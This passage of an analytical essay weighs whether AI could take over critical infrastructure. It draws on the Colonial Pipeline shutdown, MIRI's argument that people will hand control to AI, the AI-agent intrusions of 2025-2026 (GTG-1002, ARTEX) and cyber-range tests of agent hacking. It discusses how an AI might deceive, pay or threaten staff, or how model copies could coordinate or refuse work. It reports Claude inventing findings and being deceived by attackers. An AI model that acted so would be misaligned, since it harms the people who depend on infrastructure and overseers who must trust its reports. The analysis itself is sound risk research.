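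Nobody knew that morning how far the intruders had got, and the supervisor wanted to keep the malware out of the operational technology. A month after the attack, Blount told senators that even a one per cent chance that the malware was already there would have justified the shutdown, according to the hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). By then Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached those systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) says that nobody has published a technical report on the attack, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

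The attackers therefore caused a far larger disruption than the one in Poland without any process comprehension. Attackers may be able to stop a system just by making its staff distrust it. But these attackers did not control when the pipeline stopped or for how long, and they probably did not want it to stop at all. By 13 May, DarkSide's operators had told their partners that they had lost their servers and were closing, partly because of US pressure.

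### The restart, the ransom and the shortage

Colonial had never stopped the entire pipeline before, except for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, amid fears of the Y2K bug. Staff kept the fuel in the pipes under pressure to restart sooner. With the control systems offline, they read gauges along the route and reported the figures. They also drove over 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, because at first they could not rule out a physical attack as well.

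Within hours, staff were running some local lines by hand. The operations team considered running the whole system that way but decided it would be quicker to repair the computers. Running even those local lines by hand depended on older employees who had done it in the past, and Blount said many of that generation had already retired.

On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate before he knew how much of the network the attackers had encrypted. Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, the next day. The decryption key it received worked, though not perfectly. Colonial also had good backups, which took days to go through, so it is unclear how much time the key saved. A month later, staff were only just restoring seven finance systems. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, but according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, these were worth only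 $2.3 million because the price of bitcoin had fallen by more than a third.

Colonial restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May and said it was back to normal on 15 May. Fuel moves through it at about five miles an hour, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time*, so fuel for a town 1,000 miles away takes more than eight days to arrive. More than 15,000 filling stations were without fuel at the peak, and 11,667 still were on 17 May, according to Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021). Drivers made the shortage worse by panic buying, which emptied stations even in areas far from the pipeline, according to Reuters' *U.S. capital running out of gas, even as Colonial Pipeline recovers* (2021).

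The effect on prices was much smaller. Tsvetanov and Slaria compared daily prices in different cities and found that the shutdown added about 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). Most of the increase came after the pipeline reopened.

### Who has to keep working

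An intruder who controlled all of Colonial's computers and wanted the pipeline to deliver fuel for a month would still depend on the company's workforce of about 950. The intruder would also depend on people at many other companies, because Colonial does not own the fuel, the refineries or the filling stations.

| Who must act | Work that software could direct | Work that needs hands, parts or legal authority |
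|---|---|---|
| Refineries and fuel owners | Planning production, booking shipments | Running and repairing refineries, selling the fuel |
| Control-room staff | Setting pumps and valves, watching pressures | Answering to regulators for safety |
| Field technicians | Scheduling inspections | Checking leaks on the spot, replacing worn parts |
| Repair crews | Estimating where a leak is, ordering parts | Digging up and mending pipe |
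| Electricity companies | Balancing supply and demand | Repairing lines and substations |
| Truck drivers and filling stations | Planning routes, setting prices | Driving, unloading, maintaining tanks |
| Government agencies and police | Drafting documents | Granting permits and waivers, guarding sites |

AI agents could probably do most of the work in the middle column. The work in the right column is less regular, and the pumps might run for days without it. But a leak can happen at any time. During one in North Carolina, Colonial's control centre began shutting the lines a minute after an employee saw fuel on the ground, according to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. Fortune (2016) reported that after a 2016 leak in Alabama, vapours forced repair crews to stop work for a time, and Colonial considered building a temporary line around the damage.

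Both shutdowns also required decisions that only governments could make. In 2016 six states relaxed the limits on how long fuel truck drivers may work, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In 2021 officials again allowed longer hours, and also heavier loads. An intruder could forge such a waiver, but it would work only until somebody checked it.

The intruder would also have to keep all 950 employees from stopping the pipeline, since a single suspicious person could do so. If each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of noticing something wrong during the month and ordering a halt, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Even if nobody did, the pipeline would keep running only with the continued cooperation of many people.

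### The difficulty of getting people to carry out a plan

People may not do what a plan requires, even if they suspect nothing. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that other people are the greatest source of what the military theorist Clausewitz called "friction", the many things that go wrong when someone tries to carry out a plan. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone, and informants, spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that depended on people for information could be misled in the same way. People also exploit software that manages them, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they colluded to make the companies' apps raise prices.

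These examples show that people distort information and look after their own interests, but not that they stop working. Putin's army did invade, and drivers who manipulate prices still take passengers where they want to go. Friction is therefore a stronger objection to a plan that depends on secrecy or precise timing than to one in which people mostly carry on with their usual jobs. Elkus accepts that friction does not refute takeover scenarios, but he objects that human failings in these stories only ever help the AI.

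### Putting AI in charge voluntarily

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that AI won't need to seize control of infrastructure because people will give it control. Companies already connect AI to their tools and databases to save money. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns much more. The essay argues that cautious companies across the economy would lose to reckless ones in the same way.

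The essay then argues that people won't take control back in time. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week. Experts would disagree about whether a system was dangerous, and shutting AI down everywhere would require governments and companies that distrust one another to cooperate. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights instead.

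An AI may well be more likely to gain control by being put in charge than by hacking, but that doesn't solve the problems it would face as a hacker. A pipeline company that puts an AI in charge gives it passwords, manuals and staff who follow the AI's instructions, so the AI doesn't need to break into any computers. Even if MIRI's argument is entirely correct, an AI that broke into 1,000 pipeline companies would still have to find out how each pipeline worked and keep its staff at work. Past cyberattacks are also poor evidence against the argument, since hackers rarely have the owner's consent.

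Colonial's shutdown supports parts of MIRI's argument and counts against others. One supervisor stopped a vital system within about an hour, on suspicion alone and without a national debate, because the company had decided long before who could give that order. Companies could give their staff the same power over an AI. But Colonial was desperate to restart, and its chief executive paid criminals $4.4 million in the hope of saving time. If the pipeline could have restarted only under the control of an AI that some experts distrusted, the pressure to accept it would have been enormous. The people who can run the pipeline by hand are also retiring, which fits MIRI's claim that each year of dependence makes it harder to go back.

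The comparison with investment firms is less convincing for infrastructure. A trader gains a lot from deciding in a millisecond, but the owner of a pipeline that moves fuel at five miles an hour gains very little, and so loses less by having people check the AI's decisions. The owner might still dismiss those people to save their wages.

### Whether many firms add up to one command

If every company in the table put an AI in charge, each AI would have authority over only that company's part of the fuel supply. Colonial's AI could decide when to pump, but it could not order a refinery to make jet fuel or a haulage company to collect it. If the companies bought different models, the models would have to agree on a plan, and any of them might report it instead. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for saying little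 about their assumption that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter.

MIRI's essay concedes that a patchwork of models might last, but argues that every major AI company is trying to build one system that is better than all others at everything. If one of them succeeded, most firms might buy the same model. Even then, the copies would work for different owners, with different data and permissions. They might all behave alike without communicating, for instance by all refusing to work on the same day, as if they had received the same instruction. That could do great harm. But to keep fuel moving for purposes of their own, they would have to exchange information and adjust to one another's problems through channels their owners could monitor.

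The company that supplied the model could connect them much more easily, because it could change every copy with one update. Whoever controlled that company, whether a person or an AI, would come close to having central control of all its customers' systems. Hacking might then matter again, as it does when Sable replaces its developer's next product, but the hacker would need to break into only one company, because the customers would already have given the model authority over their operations.

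### Paying, deceiving and threatening staff

An AI without such authority might still get individuals to help it. Elkus cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that criminals have already extorted, bribed and blackmailed people entirely over the internet. DarkSide is good evidence that payment works. Its operators offered separate hacking groups a share of the profits, and within nine months these groups had attacked organisations in more than 15 countries. But these recruits were already criminals, and when DarkSide closed, several complained on underground forums that it had not paid them. It is much less clear that an engineer with a salary and a pension would accept a similar offer.

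Threats also work, at least for a single decision. Colonial paid within about a day and a half of finding the ransom note. Carmakal reports that extortionists may also phone and harass a victim's employees, tell its business partners about the theft and persuade journalists to write embarrassing stories. They do this to make the company pay, which takes only one decision by one executive. Using threats to keep a pipeline running for a month would require many people to give in every day, and each of them could go to the police. Colonial called the FBI on the first morning, and the attack's organisers later lost their servers and most of the ransom.

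An AI that deceived Colonial's staff would not need willing accomplices. Employees have often let hackers in by opening an infected attachment, although that takes one mistake rather than a month of work. Longer deception might be easier than it sounds if the work looks normal, because a technician who receives a routine order to replace a valve has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI issued it. An AI that only wanted fuel to keep flowing could leave the work orders and the payroll alone, and Colonial's staff would keep the pipeline running. It would need to deceive them only if it wanted something that Colonial did not, such as sending the fuel somewhere else. It would then also have to deceive the companies that owned the fuel, which would want to know why their fuel had not arrived.

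## Intrusions of 2025 and 2026 in which people directed AI agents

People ran all the intrusions described so far. Since 2025, some attackers have handed most of the work to AI agents and kept only a few decisions for themselves. Their campaigns are good evidence about whether agents can replace the operators an attacker would otherwise have to hire, but weaker evidence about coordinated control, because most of these attackers only wanted to steal data.

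### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if that means five.

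A person began each attack by entering a target. Software the group had built then divided the attack into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. The copies studied the network, tested passwords and sorted stolen data. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and no copy received the whole plan.

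Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People mainly made four decisions:

- which organisations to attack
- whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it
- whether to use stolen passwords to go further, especially into sensitive systems
- which data to take and keep

These decisions took people little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, break in and look around, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

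The first example gives a rough idea of how many intrusions one operator can supervise. An operator who spends ten minutes on every hour of Claude's work can supervise six at once, while one who spends two minutes on every four hours can supervise 120. At six intrusions each, five people on duty could have handled all thirty targets. The real number of people was probably higher, because these figures leave out the time the group spent building its software and checking what Claude told it.

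Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were public information. The hackers therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Invented findings would be a far bigger problem for a saboteur than for a thief, because an agent can check a password by trying it but would find it much harder to check whether closing a certain valve will stop a turbine.

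### How good the evidence is

Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, based on the volume and pattern of requests, which at times came several per second. The requests are good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction. They are weaker evidence for the estimate, because people may have done a lot of work with other tools, and Anthropic does not explain how it weighs a thousand automatic scans against the choice of one good target.

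Outsiders cannot check much of the account because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other security companies could use to look for the same intruders. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the operation's actual impact is unknown. It still treats the campaign as important because this appears to be the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Anthropic's records are a good source on how Claude worked, but not on how much harm the group did.

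The campaign also provides little evidence about combining intrusions. Claude worked on several targets at once but kept information about each one separate. It wrote detailed notes so that a new operator could easily take over an intrusion, and the group apparently passed some of its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Such notes could help a central planner combine what agents had learned in different networks, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used them for this. In a later analysis, Anthropic wrote that the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk hackers do, and stood out because it had an agent link those techniques.

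### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its own software, but since July 2026 other hackers have been able to download a similar program called ARTEX. It is made for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents pursues it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), hackers have misused ARTEX since at least August. Its developer withdrew it in October because of the abuse, but copies still circulate.

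Anthropic could ban the accounts GTG-1002 was using. An ARTEX user is harder to cut off because the program has no AI model of its own and works with many different ones. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, which showed no sign of refusing requests that looked like penetration testing.

On 5 December 2026 the FBI published a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). An executive order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the title does not mean that the attackers have superhuman AI. The FBI describes attackers who have automated the stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to copying out its data, and calls ARTEX one example of a wider shift.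 Agents can change and retry a failed request, or use a newly found password, faster than a person could.

People still set the objective, but according to the November notice, ARTEX needs minimal human interaction after that. Anthropic's account is more informative because it covers who approved what and how long it took. Neither FBI notice includes who reads the stolen files, who decides that an intrusion has achieved enough, or who sells the data.

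The number of victims is also unknown. The December notice refers to campaigns in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, but names no victims and gives no total. Skinner reports that CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. That count excludes installations on private networks and doesn't distinguish criminals' panels from those of people testing their own systems.

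Even so, ARTEX attacks were common by late 2026. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents over three weeks in November. They work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but the FBI and CISA describe the same trend.

### One suspect and several banks

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The FBI says about 67,000 people had their personal information stolen. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the culprit may be a single 26-year-old in southern China who used ARTEX and Claude Code, as reported in AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

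If CrowdStrike is right, one person ran several intrusions into banks within a few weeks. Individual hackers robbed several companies before AI agents existed, so this case alone doesn't prove that agents made the intrusions possible. But it fits the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. State groups have adopted ARTEX too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying campaign against several high-value targets.

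### ConnectWise and the 2,250 organisations

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in the four days to 14 October the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and all of them failed. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 98 per cent of the activity consisted of responses that an account was locked, so the agents were mostly trying passwords on accounts that had already stopped accepting them.

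The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, which sells a backup service for Microsoft 365 data. Customers had already given this service access to their accounts, so stolen credentials for it gave the group a way into many organisations at once. In some of them, the agents explored, set up lasting access and changed users' privileges. In terms of the earlier formula, F + cK, the attackers had many victims but few different systems to understand, because all these customers used the same Microsoft platform.

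Published accounts disagree about how many organisations the group got into. Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 customers' systems but, as Kapko notes, did not disclose how many were compromised. The FBI's notice of 13 November said the attack had "enabled access" to all 2,250. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) printed a version six days later in which the attack had only resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. The second wording fits Microsoft's account better. Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

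In several successful intrusions, the group went from first targeting an organisation to having privileged access in under three hours. Gaining that access is only part of the work for which the earlier SolarWinds calculation assumed 40 hours per network. ConnectWise shut the service down on 17 October, two days after the group turned to it. One company's decision could close that route into all its customers, but it would not necessarily remove any access the agents had already set up elsewhere.

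### What stops the agents

Ordinary defences still stop some of these attacks. The FBI says security software blocked agents using ARTEX when they tried to reach the machines that control a whole network. Hackers in an earlier AI-assisted campaign, which Amazon investigated, moved on when they met stronger security. Carrier Management (2026) reports that once inside a network, they "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. That was in February 2026, and agents have improved since. Failures are also less of a problem for an attacker using agents than for one using human operators, because sending an agent to the next target takes little effort.

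ARTEX agents produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and their users appear to rely on finishing before anyone reacts. The SolarWinds intruders instead avoided attention and remained undetected for months. The FBI now recommends that organisations let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected systems automatically, with staff reviewing its decisions afterwards. If many organisations do this, attackers will lose some of the advantage of speed. However, the FBI recommends that organisations' own AI tools, if they read emails or invoices from outside, should not be able to make a payment until a person has approved it.

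Agents also create records that investigators can find. Anthropic could study GTG-1002's sessions with Claude, and Wiz obtained the leaked logs of one ARTEX operator. CJ Moses, who runs Amazon's information security, said that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoy servers captured requests containing agents' working memory. Unlike human operators, who keep much of their plan in their heads, a group of agents has to write its plan down or send it somewhere, and someone else could read each message.

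### Siemens controllers

All the attacks above were on office networks and cloud services. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The agencies reported that the attackers used AI to write programs that looked like ordinary monitoring tools but could read and change a controller's memory. The attackers sought out controllers that were poorly protected or reachable from the internet, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

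The agencies reported no physical effects but listed damaged equipment, safety incidents and interrupted production as possible. They judged that the attackers were probably testing their tools and studying possible targets to cause disruption later. The agencies did not identify the attackers or give the number of controllers involved. They described AI only as a way to write attack programs faster and with less expertise, so this campaign is not evidence that agents can run an attack on industrial equipment.

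*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes an assessment by Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of industrial systems. He called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and thought the second half would take little effort. He is probably right about crude effects. Somebody who can change a controller's memory may well be able to stop the machine it runs, and the intruders at the smaller Polish plant needed only about a week to stop a turbine. Causing a specific effect would still take a lot of effort. The memory might contain the number 40, for example, without any indication of whether it is a temperature, a tank level or a motor speed, or of what would happen if it were changed to 80.

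### Who made the decisions

People started all of these campaigns, unlike the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which agents acted without human direction. The table compares what those people decided once their campaigns were under way, as far as outsiders know.

| Campaign | Who chose the targets | Who judged the results | What joined the intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Claude sorted them, people checked and approved | The group's software ran them side by side |
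| South Korean banks | Probably one person | Unknown | The same suspect |
| Storm-0940 | The group, for ConnectWise | Agents chose many next steps, the rest is unknown | One supplier that the victims shared |
| Siemens controllers | Unidentified people | Probably people | No known link |

Agents may next take over the choice of targets. The FBI warns that agents can work out which organisations trust one another and attack a poorly defended supplier to reach a better defended customer. A person would then name only the final target, and agents would choose which other organisations to attack on the way to it.

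AI agents have already removed most of the limit that the number of skilled operators placed on theft from office networks and cloud services. GTG-1002's operators spent minutes on stages that took Claude hours, and ARTEX has made similar automation available to people who could not build it. An attacker still has to choose worthwhile targets, catch false findings and use the stolen data, but none of this needs a skilled operator for every network. There is no comparable evidence for industrial systems.

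### Whether anyone used many victims together

Only one known campaign by people directing AI agents comes close to the takeover scenarios in which an AI hacks its way to more computing power. Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers paid access to AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Unlike in the scenarios, people ran the campaign, and its scale was much smaller, as far as anyone has reported.

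It required very little coordination, however. The stolen keys were interchangeable. The attackers did not need to know what business a victim was in, or make two victims' systems act at the same moment. The ConnectWise attack reached many victims by a single route, but the agents then worked on each one separately.

A series of American outages in November 2026 looked more like coordinated control, but officials later attributed most of them to technical faults. Within a few days, failures hit Microsoft 365, several large banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights across the country for hours. The outages began the same week the FBI issued its ARTEX notice, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to ARTEX.

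## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks

Attackers don't publish how often their agents fail, so incident reports are a poor guide to the agents' reliability. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are a better guide because researchers can repeat the same attack from the same starting point and record every failure. By the summer of 2026, the best AI models could take over a small, undefended company network in most attempts.

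### What a cyber range measures

In simpler hacking tests, a model must exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of these tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

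A range tests whether an agent can link dozens of such steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments, and the agent must complete 32 steps to take it over. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests how it would gain that access.

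Researchers count how many steps an agent completes and how often it reaches the end. Some steps take longer than others. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March 2026, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or more than two-thirds, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need for all 32.

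Scores also depend on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the researchers allow. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million, so a test with a lower limit would not have shown that any model could finish it.

### From partial progress to complete attacks

The March paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, but no model completed every step. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third step.

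In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company network, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computing, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, a newer version of the same model did much better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

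In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot was about to let anyone download. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two finished in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success still matters because a developer can't ban people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

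Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the company network test in eight of ten attempts later that month, according to AISI findings quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the leading models, because a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would complete at least eight of ten about one time in six.

Newer models have done better on other tests. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it published for the two models. In September, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

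### Getting in and getting further

AISI's results come from very few networks, which experts built by hand. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, had AI agents build simulated networks instead. The agents attacked 239 known software flaws one at a time and recorded what each attack gave the intruder, such as the ability to read files or run commands. A program then looked for flaws that an intruder could exploit one after another. The resulting test, RangeBench, has 287 chains of three vulnerable machines, each in a deeper segment of the network than the last. Each chain appears in four networks of different sizes, with about 7 to 50 visible machines, for a total of 1,148 networks.

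Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. For the first three columns of results in the table, the agent received a map of the network, the flaws to exploit and any passwords it needed. For the last column, it received only the address of the first machine and the objective.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Took all three, if it took the first | Took all three without hints |
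|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 4.5% |

Between a quarter and almost half of the attempts that took the first machine therefore failed later. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 74 per cent of attempts, and then succeeded about 87 per cent of the time at each of the next two. Some of the improvement is probably due to selection, because the attempts that got past the first machine were more often on easy ranges, but the gap still looks more like an accumulation of ordinary failures than a special weakness at attacking machines deeper in a network. At 87 per cent each, an agent that had to take ten more machines in a row would succeed about a quarter of the time.

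Information made a much bigger difference than depth. A map alone raised Kimi-K3's success from 15.4 to 20.1 per cent, whereas the full set of hints raised it to 55.7 per cent. This supports the claim that understanding a network is a bottleneck separate from the skill of attacking it, although the full hints went well beyond that understanding by naming the flaws and supplying the passwords. Success was about ten percentage points lower in larger networks. Some of that loss may come from the time limit, because GLM-5.2's median attempt in the largest networks lasted the full hour.

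These four were not the strongest models available. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, which had finished The Last Ones, and found that it struggled on a wider set of networks. The test has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, plus 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. Six AI systems were compared under the same instructions and step limits. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, came first, solving 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1 per cent of those on web applications. Concrete hints raised these figures to 46.3 and 33.0 per cent.

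Liu and colleagues also found that results varied between repeated runs and that agents often failed to complete a chain of steps. A model that can take over one simulated company network may therefore do worse on another.

### How much the software around a model matters

A language model needs a harness to act as an agent. This is software that connects the model to tools, stores what it has learned and returns the results of each action. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, left out the harness in its main comparison to test what models could do alone. Eighteen models each controlled one attacking computer and typed commands one at a time against a company network. Each model's overall score was the average of how far it got in the intrusion and how well it found flaws in finished programs without seeing the source code.

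In September, Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, and the next model had 49. Four models gained administrator control of the whole network, but only Mythos did so without starting with a stolen password. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13 points. It got into the network but no further. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 a harness, it "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. That may overstate the harness's effect. Sonnet 5 had scored zero at finding flaws, which made up half of the total score, and a harness could make it a much better intruder without making it equally good at finding flaws. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product for stopping AI attacks, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results.

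The finding is still plausible, because GTG-1002 and the users of ARTEX also relied on harnesses. Booz Allen had not tested Chinese models with the best available harnesses, the combination most relevant to ARTEX. AISI estimated that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, one attempt on each of the 18,000 networks in the SolarWinds example would cost about $1.5 million with Opus 4.6 or $21,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't get nearly as far as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, but a good harness might make up part of the difference.

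Booz Allen's ranking also went out of date quickly. By 28 October, three models had reached the level that only Mythos had reached in September, according to the updated index of 30 models (Booz Allen, 2026). Claude Opus 5 came first, gaining full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without a stolen password.

### Two calculations about reliability

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and an agent has a 98 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing them all is

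0.98^32 ≈ 0.52, or 52 per cent.

Now suppose a plan requires thirty sites to fail together, and the agents have a 90 per cent chance of success at each site. If the sites are independent, the chance that all thirty attacks succeed is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent.

If the chance at each site were 80 per cent, like Opus 5's score on The Last Ones, the chance of every attack working would be about one in 800. Agents that can rob most of their victims could therefore still almost always fail at a plan that needs every attack to work. But both calculations depend heavily on their assumptions, and different ones can make the same agents look very reliable.

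If the agent in the first example could try each step twice, and the tries were independent, its chance of finishing would rise from 52 to nearly 99 per cent. If it could only restart the whole attack, three attempts would give it an 89 per cent chance of finishing at least once. Two tries at each of the thirty sites would raise the chance of succeeding at all of them from 4 to 74 per cent, and three tries would raise it to 97 per cent.

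Retries help much less if the agent fails for the same reason each time. Models that needed at least 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones would not have finished it in ten separate attempts of 10 million tokens each. A failed attempt on a real network can also alert the owner, which makes the next one harder. Retries would help less with timed sabotage than with theft, because agents can spend weeks retrying the preparation for a joint attack but can't retry an order that has to take effect at a particular minute.

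Most of the Polish wind and solar sites had the same make of controller, so an attack that worked at one was likely to work at the others. In the extreme case, where the attack works at every site or at none, the chance of success at all thirty sites is 90 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the outcomes are independent. The average number of successes is 27 either way, but the risk of complete failure rises from practically zero to 10 per cent. Mistakes shared by copies of one AI model have the same effect.

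The steps within one attack also differ in difficulty. If every step were equally hard, a model that finishes The Last Ones three times in ten would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time and complete about 18 steps on average, whereas Mythos Preview completed 22 in April. Its failures came later than equal difficulty would predict, probably because a few difficult steps near the end caused many of them. Improving at those steps could raise the completion rate very quickly, which may partly explain why scores rose so fast in 2026.

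An attacker may not need every site. If any 25 of the 30 are enough, the chance of success is 93 per cent, even if the sites are independent and the attacker cannot retry. The 4 per cent figure applies only to a plan that needs 30 particular sites, all different, at the same time and with no second try. A plan to disable a rival's power supply while sparing one's own might come close to meeting those conditions, but a plan to cause as many blackouts as possible would not. Within a single intrusion, an agent that stops at step 22 may also have found files worth stealing.

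### What the ranges leave out

AISI's two ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers built in a route to the end. RangeBench has a similar bias because Jiang and colleagues kept only the 62 per cent of candidate ranges that an agent with instructions had finished. A real network may have no such route, or security staff may detect the agent before it finds one. These differences make agents look more capable than they would be against a well-run company, so the tests favour the view that access leads easily to control.

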